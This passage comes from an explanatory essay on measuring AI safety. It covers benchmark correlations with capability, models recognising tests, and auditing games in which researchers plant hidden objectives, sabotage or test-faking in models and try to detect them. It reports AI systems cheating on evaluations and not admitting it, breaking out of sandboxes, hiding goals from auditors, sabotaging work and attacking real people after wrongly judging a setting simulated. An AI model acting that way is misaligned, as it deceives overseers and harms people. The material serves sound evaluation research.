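| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
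| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
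| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers had used both in experiments on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The correlations with training computation were similar (0.83 for TruthfulQA, for instance), so a developer could expect better scores on many of these benchmarks just from training a larger model.

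ETHICS mostly tests knowledge of morality, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS and flattered users more. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability, because small changes in design can matter a great deal. Some questions in the bias benchmark BBQ leave out the information needed to answer, to test whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Scores on these questions have a correlation of −0.37 with capability. For the comparison versions, which include the information, the correlation is 0.77. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the comparison versions as a safety metric.

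Capability can affect a measure of calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose one model always reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, while another always reports 99 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration error is zero, and the second is overconfident. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the overconfident model scores 0.10 against the calibrated model's 0.24. This happens because the Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error, and that term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 percent. Across real language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration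 error alone.

### What a correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues want new safety benchmarks to report their correlation with capability, and want developers to claim safety progress only for gains beyond those that capability brings. This is a sensible rule for crediting research, but a highly correlated benchmark can still matter for safety. If larger models make fewer false statements about drug doses, patients are safer whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues mostly accept this, and conclude that researchers should let scaling fix such problems and work on the ones that persist. That advice is good only if the improvement continues and arrives before people depend on the models.

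A correlation across models also can't establish what a benchmark measures. Companies that can afford more computation may also employ more people to make their models honest. Even a perfect test of honesty would then correlate strongly with capability, because honesty and capability would both depend on the company's budget. Holding the model fixed avoids this problem. If a new training method raises one model's honesty score without changing its capability scores, the correlation across other models doesn't undermine the result. Ren and colleagues reply that norms for holding the model fixed have been weak in practice, since anyone who wants a better score can ignore them and use a more capable model. That is more reason to distrust developers' benchmark claims than to distrust a careful experiment that uses the same benchmark.

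A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark scored by coin flips would have a correlation near zero. WMDP's correlation of −0.88 is as far from zero as QuALITY's, because WMDP also measures what models know. WMDP is harder to misuse only because more knowledge lowers the score.

The correlations can also change as models do. ANLI, a set of language questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong, may once have measured a separate kind of robustness, but by 2024 its correlation was 0.82.

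In a newer study of conduct, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they cheated, for example by looking up answers or working around network restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, and the more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI attributed the differences to how developers had trained the models. This is consistent with the idea that conduct can vary separately from capability, but five models is a very small sample. If the models' order on cheating were random, there would be a 1 in 15 chance of a correlation of 0.8 or more with capability, and a real but moderate correlation could easily be missed.

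Cheating also affects capability scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has exploited the test. A capability score based on these results would partly measure the model's tendency to cheat.

### Pass rates and exposure to harm

Even a benchmark that is independent of capability may say little about risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified them by hand, so their counts are approximate:

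- 170 (81 percent) test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, with prompts or triggers they had also fixed in advance. Only two look for failures that nobody had foreseen.
- 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.
- 79 (38 percent) ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard.

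The first finding matters most for agendas aimed at future systems, since a fixed list of known failures can't include new kinds of failure. The second means a score has no clear relation to the amount of harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve people's exposure to toxic text.

One proposal is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. The proposal's example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and estimates how common the requests are from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model fails to refuse 2.2 percent of self-harm requests, which make up 0.05 percent of real queries. Multiplying the two (0.022 × 0.0005) gives 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries.

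| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and differs from the figures Yu and colleagues give for the last two categories, which are equivalent to about 11,500 and 1,200. In the recalculated figures, exposure to sexual content is about 800 times exposure to self-harm content, although the failure rates differ only sevenfold.

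This is closer to what a regulator or a company needs to know, but it still leaves out how bad each failure is. In another example, about teenagers who consult chatbots on mental health, Yu and colleagues add estimates of severity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time in suicide-attempt scenarios. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mostly because its estimated share of these users was 59 percent, compared with 3 percent for Claude. Such a number is useful for deciding where to act first, but it would be a poor measure of progress in alignment because a developer's result could improve when it lost users, even if its model behaved no better.

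The method also needs a record of how often the dangerous situation arises. Such a record exists for requests about self-harm, but not for opportunities to disable human oversight of a whole company's AI systems. The observed frequency of those opportunities may be zero until the first time it matters, and multiplying by zero would make any failure rate look harmless.

### Models that recognize a test

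Models have become better at recognizing tests as their other abilities have improved. A safety score could therefore rise with capability because larger models detect more tests, and the correlation that Ren and colleagues calculate would look the same as if those models had become safer.

The news outlet Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* on Anthropic's assessment of the model, released in 2025. In one set of automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing a test about 13 percent of the time, much more than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Because a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", which had grown stronger during training, and suppressed them by changing the model's activations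 as it ran.

The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explained part of the improvement but not all of it. The company suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, that noticing a test reminds the model of its principles, but it could not rule out that noticing tests accounted for some of the low deception rates.

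The experiment tests the objection directly. If the improvement had come entirely from recognizing tests, suppressing that recognition should have removed it. But a model that represents suspicion less strongly may also be easier to fool, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect of the suppression. And the researchers could suppress only the representations they had found.

Later models suspect tests more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses the weakening of oversight. In one test before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

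Such a figure can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and sees no misbehaviour. If every run is equally informative, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the model suspects a test in 960 of the runs, only 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7 percent. Those 40 runs are probably also unusual, since something about them made the test hard to notice. But the model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting on it, so the evidence may be weakened less than these numbers suggest.

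Anthropic has tried to count the cases where recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In its audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internal state represents the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means this state is connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, against 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The 43 percent figure is consistent with the 96 percent figure because a model can consider whether it is being tested without letting the answer affect what it does.

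cheema's complaint is that Anthropic counts these cases but barely estimates what happens in them. The choice affected might be a refusal that the model would otherwise not have made, or a rash action that it takes because nothing seems real. Without the direction and size of the effect, readers of a safety assessment don't know how far to adjust its results, or which way.

### Which way the scores are wrong

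OpenAI found a case in which safety tests made models look worse than they were, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. *How we measure alignment* describes the study, which looked at models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself and what it rewards. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about a test's purpose help explain the difference. A model might go around a blocked path if it thinks the block is part of a puzzle, but stop at the same warning on a customer's computer.

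Models that did better on the test nevertheless tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore give inaccurate misbehaviour rates and still rank two models correctly. The ranking is most reliable when both models recognize tests about equally often and react in the same way. Comparisons across generations, which are the ones that matter for measuring progress, are less reliable because newer models recognize tests more often. OpenAI also points out that a test may seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next.

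A model can also wrongly believe that nothing in its situation is real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reconstructed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

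They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A model that excuses bad behaviour by calling the situation a test can use the same excuse elsewhere, as Mythos 5 did. Evaluators still discount good behaviour when the model recognizes a test, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

### More realistic tests

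One response is to make tests harder to recognize. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Petri, a tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results when the target model runs a command or opens a file. The target can often tell from these invented results that it is being tested.

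To measure this, the researchers gave the target model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and had it pick the more realistic one. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. With ordinary Petri audits, the rate was 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 percent for Opus 4.8, 1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 14 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The main technique improves each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it. The auditor drafts four versions. Another copy of the target model criticizes anything in each draft that looks like a test, and the auditor revises the draft. After two rounds of this, copies of the target compare the four revised drafts in a knockout contest, and the audit continues with the winner. This raised the realism scores to 26, 7, 6 and 23 percent respectively. A second technique, for coding tasks, places the target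 inside software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code. On those tasks, it raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 9 to 21 percent, but Opus 4.8's only from 2 to 3 percent.

The gains are real but leave a wide gap, since even Sonnet 4.6 still picked the genuine transcript in about three quarters of the comparisons. The measure also depends on the cooperation of the model under test, which supplies the criticism and judges the result. That model is the right judge in one sense, because its own suspicion is what matters. But a model could withhold its best clues in order to keep recognizing tests, and the realism score would still rise.

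Making the audits more realistic raised measured misbehaviour for three of the models and lowered it for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour had been drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. Those audits had provoked such steps by combining documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no responsible person to contact. The realistic versions never combined all three, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 had tended to refuse when the harmful purpose was stated openly. In realistic audits it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, sometimes even though its reasoning showed that it had noticed the problem.

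The old and new rates therefore measure partly different things, so a developer who switches to more realistic tests can no longer compare new models with earlier ones. The audits also drifted away from the behaviour they were supposed to test, particularly for GPT-5.5, whose criticism seldom took the audit's purpose into account. Ahlqvist and colleagues found more misbehaviour in current models when they used the same amount of computation on longer, less realistic audits. They recommend the more realistic audits when the concern is that a model might be gaming the test.

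OpenAI also removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. The test begins realistically, but when the task involves tools, another model has to simulate their responses, and inconsistencies can reveal that the setting is artificial. Monitoring models at work inside the company avoids simulation, but monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and users and tasks change from one model to the next.

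### The dispute over falling misbehaviour rates

Anthropic's recent models misbehave less in safety tests, but they also say more often that they suspect a test, which is a reason to doubt the improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet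 5, a lower-tier model, did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but was significantly more likely to say that it was being tested.

One argument for taking the falling rates at face value is that recognition of tests has grown much less than misbehaviour has shrunk. Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox in 3.3 percent of scenarios, about a sixth of the rate for Mythos 5.1, but recognizing a test affected a choice in almost the same share of audits for both models (36 and 35 percent). These figures come from different tests, so Opus 5.5 might recognize sandbox scenarios in particular. Recognition could explain the whole difference only if something like that were true. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 also found some real improvement beyond the part that depended on recognition.

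Sceptics can answer that both arguments concern ordinary misbehaviour, where a model takes a forbidden shortcut to finish its task, whereas a scheming model would choose when to misbehave. AISI found no sabotage of research in tests of three Claude models from 2025, including Sonnet 4.5, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. This is Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem. Evidence that today's models take fewer shortcuts because they are better aligned does not resolve it for a system that has a reason to wait before misbehaving.

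Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on each new model would narrow the disagreement. If misbehaviour kept falling with each generation even when test recognition was suppressed, recognition could not be the main cause of the decline, to the extent that the suppression worked. If the rate fell only without suppression, the sceptics would have a strong case.

Even a real fall in the rate may not make a model less dangerous. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic described Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as its best-aligned to date and also as probably posing the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whose greater care is offset by taking climbers to more dangerous places. The sandbox rate fell by a factor of about 13 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the expected harm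 would be unchanged if the later model had 13 times as many opportunities to do damage, or did 13 times as much damage when it misbehaved.

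## Auditing-game wins

If a safety test finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model has no serious flaw or the test missed one. Researchers can tell which if they planted a flaw themselves. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The investigators win if they identify the flaw, and the *auditing success rate* is the share of audits they win.

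A developer who trusted this rate could calculate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a new model has a hidden goal. Suppose that chance is 10 percent before the audit, and the auditors never raise false alarms. A clean audit then lowers it to about 2 percent if the auditors find 80 percent of hidden goals, but only to about 8 percent if they find 20 percent. This calculation works only if the auditors are as good at finding real hidden goals as planted ones.

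### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The target was a language model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that grade answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models learn to imitate human ratings but make systematic errors, which a model in training can learn to exploit.

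*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic planted the objective. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate or answers that end by recommending a film. It then trained the model to write answers with these features and to hide its reason for doing so. The documents also gave the model a reason for secrecy, because one of the invented errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour.

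The researchers left five of the errors out of the second stage. If the model exploited these too, after only reading about them, it had probably learned to seek high scores in general, rather than just picking up a list of habits.

Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The model had learned not to reveal this objective when responding as the assistant, but it sometimes did so in other roles. It revealed information about the reward models' errors in 1.2 percent of samples when prompted to write the user's next message, and in 11.4 percent when given an unfinished sentence about "the assistant" to complete.

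Three wins in four attempts are weak evidence of how good any method is. Even if the teams had been identical, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with any true success rate from about 20 to 99 percent. The winners also had an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents. This may have made the objective easier to spot, and real auditors might lack that help.

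The replication used the same documents but a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and simpler training in the later stages. The new model also exploited errors that it had only read about, and it hid its objective better than the original did. The two kinds of prompt that had worked on the original revealed at most a trace of the new model's objective. An ordinary SAE for Llama had one latent that was active when the model exploited an error, but Sheshadri and colleagues held no game with the new model, so they don't know whether this latent would have helped a team win. Whether the prompts seem to work therefore depends on which model a researcher tests, even though the two models had nearly the same hidden objective.

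### Agents that can play again

Repeating the game would give better statistics, but human investigators can't replay it once they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to recruit a large sample. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start every run without knowing the answer. Researchers can test whether a tool is useful by running the agent many times with it and many times without it.

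Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it solved the original game 13 percent of the time, and it often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis. The rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and an outer process combined their findings. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 43 percent of the time. Since Anthropic used many agents, either they tended to miss the same things or the outer process often failed to recognise the right answer.

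Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used to score it, so the rates may be lower on a new problem. Anthropic's agents also sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor. A second Anthropic agent, built to search widely for any concerning behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

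### AuditBench

A single target can't show whether a method works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. These include giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code.

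The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations designed to show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators discover the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. In an earlier summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts on about 9 percent. To make the game harder, the researchers collected confessions and had another model rewrite them so that they gave nothing away. They trained one version of each target to imitate the rewritten answers, and another to imitate them and also avoid the original ones, using a method called KTO. The second version hid its behaviour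 better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the target and add to the target's instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts at each target with each tool set, so each overall success rate is an average over 896 runs.

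| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that steers the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of Petri's automated audits | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tool sets rely on unusual prompts. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message, as in the 2025 game. In text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. When the agent used these techniques by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. The improvement came from a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

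Tools that read or alter the target's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. On the easiest group of targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three points. This seems to conflict with the 2025 results, in which interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to the agent's wins.

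How the agent received the information may explain some of the difference. With sparse autoencoders and two similar tools, the AuditBench agent got readings from 50 fixed, general prompts and could not run the tools on its own conversations. A model that behaves differently only with Anthropic's researchers may have little unusual internal activity when it answers a general question. The AuditBench results are therefore better evidence against these particular tools than against reading internals in general.

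How the target learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of targets and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training against confession. On that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool set, text completion with a helper, succeeded in about 85 percent of runs on models trained on documents. Those models were half of the targets, so the tool set's overall rate of 58.0 percent implies a rate of about 31 percent on models trained on transcripts.

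### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues did a simpler check of each tool by giving its output to a language model and asking whether the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found three causes for it.

First, the agent underused good tools. When it had text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool in two thirds of runs. The version with a helper reliably exposed certain behaviours, but without the helper the agent found them only about 15 percent of the time.

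Misleading output also drew the agent away from better methods. Targets steered towards honesty often gave false confessions, which the agent then investigated. Petri's standard scenarios mostly test for high-stakes sabotage, which few AuditBench models are prone to. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many of those questions followed up on problems the summaries suggested. With Petri, the agent detected one model's deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected another's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

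The third difficulty was forming the right hypothesis from good evidence. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE revealed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This clue would help someone who already suspected cheating on coding tests, but the agent followed it with general questions about puzzles and code.

A success rate therefore depends on the tool, the agent and the set of targets. A more capable agent might use the same SAE output well, which could change the ranking of tools without any change in the tools themselves. This is partly good news for a long-horizon agenda, since the auditors of future systems will presumably have better agents. But it also makes success rates hard to compare over time unless researchers keep the agent fixed, and an improvement measured with an outdated agent may not carry over to the agents that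 auditors will use.

Some tools clearly helped in particular cases. On one model that expresses scepticism of AI regulation, the agent won 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and 8 of 16 with the SAE, which pointed it to AI governance. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised this to 14, and two of the prompting tools with helpers raised it to 15. No internal tool helped on the models that favour Anthropic's researchers. With user sampling and a helper, these models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent won at least 14 of 16 runs on the two versions trained less strongly against confession.

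### What a win means with ten guesses

AuditBench counts a run as a win if any of the agent's ten guesses is right, with no penalty for wrong guesses. The agent doesn't have to say which guess it believes. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random, without talking to the target, and win 71 percent of the time, more often than agents did with any tool set. The investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not given the list, but the list is now public and later investigator models may see it in training.

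Even without the list, anybody might suspect several of these behaviours in a chatbot. An agent that always guessed flattery, deference to users and invented citations would win 21 percent of the time if the judge accepted its wording, close to the average of 22.2 percent on the hardest targets. Guessing does not explain the differences between tools, since the agent had ten guesses with each, or the agent's record on behaviours as specific as the one involving animal welfare. Running the agent with no access to the target would show how much of the 35.5 percent comes from guessing.

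If each win contains one correct guess, about one guess in 17 was right even with the best tool set, though some of the others may have been right about quirks that Llama already had. That rate may be acceptable early in an audit, when the aim is to produce ideas to test. Such guesses are less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because the agent would also make ten guesses about a model with no planted flaw.

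Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, counted false alarms as errors. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions. A human auditor had two hours and an automated auditing agent to work out which were which. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model, which sorted all five correctly. A coin toss for each model would do this about once in 32 attempts.

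The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. As in AuditBench, the agent had evidence that it failed to use. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined about 2,100 transcripts into a report and average scores. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

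Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A win under these conditions shows that the audit catches a flaw that is fairly easy to find. Audits have done worse on harder cases. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

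### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Researchers can justify testing on planted flaws by making them harder to find than real ones, so that a method that succeeds in the game should also succeed in practice. *Three types of model organism* calls models built for this purpose "worst-case" and puts AuditBench in this group. The other two types are models that acquire a flaw through realistic training and models built to reproduce a feared property for study.

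AuditBench's models have learned not to confess, which makes them harder to audit, but they may be unusually easy to audit in another way, because the training that planted the behaviour can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) found such traces in versions of the AuditBench models built on a smaller Qwen model. The researchers collected 18,584 completions from models trained on documents, without telling them that they were PRISM-4, and 15.2 percent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer anyway. In a sample of 300 of these, 41 percent of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, and in about half of those the model also described its hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

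This would help explain why text completion works so well on models trained on documents. When asked to continue a plain text, the target may reproduce the kind of document it learned from. An independent team replying to Arcadia reported a tool that searches for such leaks by comparing the target with a trusted model. An auditor using the tool found the planted behaviour in 73 percent of AuditBench runs and in nearly all runs on models trained on documents. The team considers this a problem, because a future deceptive model would not have learned its deception from documents describing it.

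### The same flaw, planted seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, directly tested how much it matters how a quirk is planted in a model. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways. In six, they took a finished model and trained it further on transcripts, invented documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. In the seventh, "integrated" method, they changed part of the data in one of the model's original training stages, so the model learned the quirk along with its other habits.

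A stronger quirk might be easier to detect, whatever method produced it, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions showed each quirk about equally often on relevant prompts, nearly always within six percentage points of the integrated version. They then looked for the quirks with four tools that read or alter a model's internals.

Detection still varied greatly. The integrated version was usually among the hardest to read, but the ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, and sometimes with the base model or tool. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier researchers had recommended to make the traces less obvious, was unreliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered detection in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had much less effect, so chance variation between training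 runs probably does not explain the results.

The researchers also trained 96 fresh models on the flawed models' answers, a process called distillation. These students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified the quirk only 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for the original 61 models. When the teacher had learned from pairs of answers after its normal training, the oracles identified the quirk in its students only 6.0 percent of the time. This may be because the teachers learned from oddly written text, while the students saw only the teachers' ordinary answers. If natural flaws leave traces more like those in the students, the usual auditing games greatly overstate how well these tools work.

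Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about a billion parameters and quirks unrelated to safety, so the exact figures may not apply to leading models. Two models that show a quirk equally often can also differ in other ways. But the experiment shows that the success rate on one set of planted flaws can depend heavily on how researchers planted them. AuditBench's overall scores also depend on its designers' choice to include equal numbers of models trained on transcripts and models trained on documents. With nine models trained on transcripts for every one trained on documents, the best tool set would have scored about 37 percent instead of 58 percent.

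Most of the tools in the Lottery experiments also worked better when they could compare the flawed model with the model it came from. Auditors of a new frontier model often have no version that they know to be free of the flaw.

### Damaged models

The training that plants a flaw can also damage the model in other ways. Arcadia compared AuditBench's models, and some others, with the models they were trained from. Most of the trained models expressed much less consistent preferences, and many followed instructions less well, even when they scored almost as high on a test of general knowledge. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56 percent of the time, while the Qwen model it was built on did so every time. It also sometimes filled its reasoning with meaningless words.

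One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new format, which probably explained this failure, and that their main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter called most of the evidence weak, arguing that the losses in general knowledge were small and that nobody should expect a model trained to speak like a poet to follow precise instructions. This commenter still agreed that the planted behaviours are more conspicuous than they should be in a test of auditing.

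AuditBench reports that an early version of its KTO-trained models often wrote the user's reply after finishing their own, because about 11 percent of the training examples had the wrong speaker. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. Three of the retrained models kept on average 95.4 percent of Llama's performance at following instructions, although they sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

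Such damage could make an audit too easy, if strange behaviour attracts attention, or too hard, if a damaged model no longer represents its flaw in a readable way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found signs of both in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They first re-examined 19 of the Lottery models with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. The tool revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), so damage seems to have made the tool look less effective than it would on a healthy model.

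They then trained models to have one of three biases in medical reasoning and had an agent audit 163 of them. Among models with a racial bias, written reasoning and a tool that reads activations both revealed more about the bias when the model had better medical accuracy. Among those with a gender bias, the same tool revealed less when the model had kept more of its conversational ability. These correlations do not show that damage caused the difference. They also give researchers no simple rule for correcting a success rate, because the direction of the error depends on the flaw.

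Wang and colleagues have a partial remedy, which is to mix the flawed model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

W₀ is the original model's weights, W₁ is the flawed model's weights, and q is the flawed model's share. One model that favoured aggressive treatment for young patients showed the bias just as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while its medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved back towards the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to be useful. The researchers also recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers. They advise against adding general conversations to the training data because this made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Both they and Arcadia warn that these checks are also open to Goodhart's law.

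### Repairing the test

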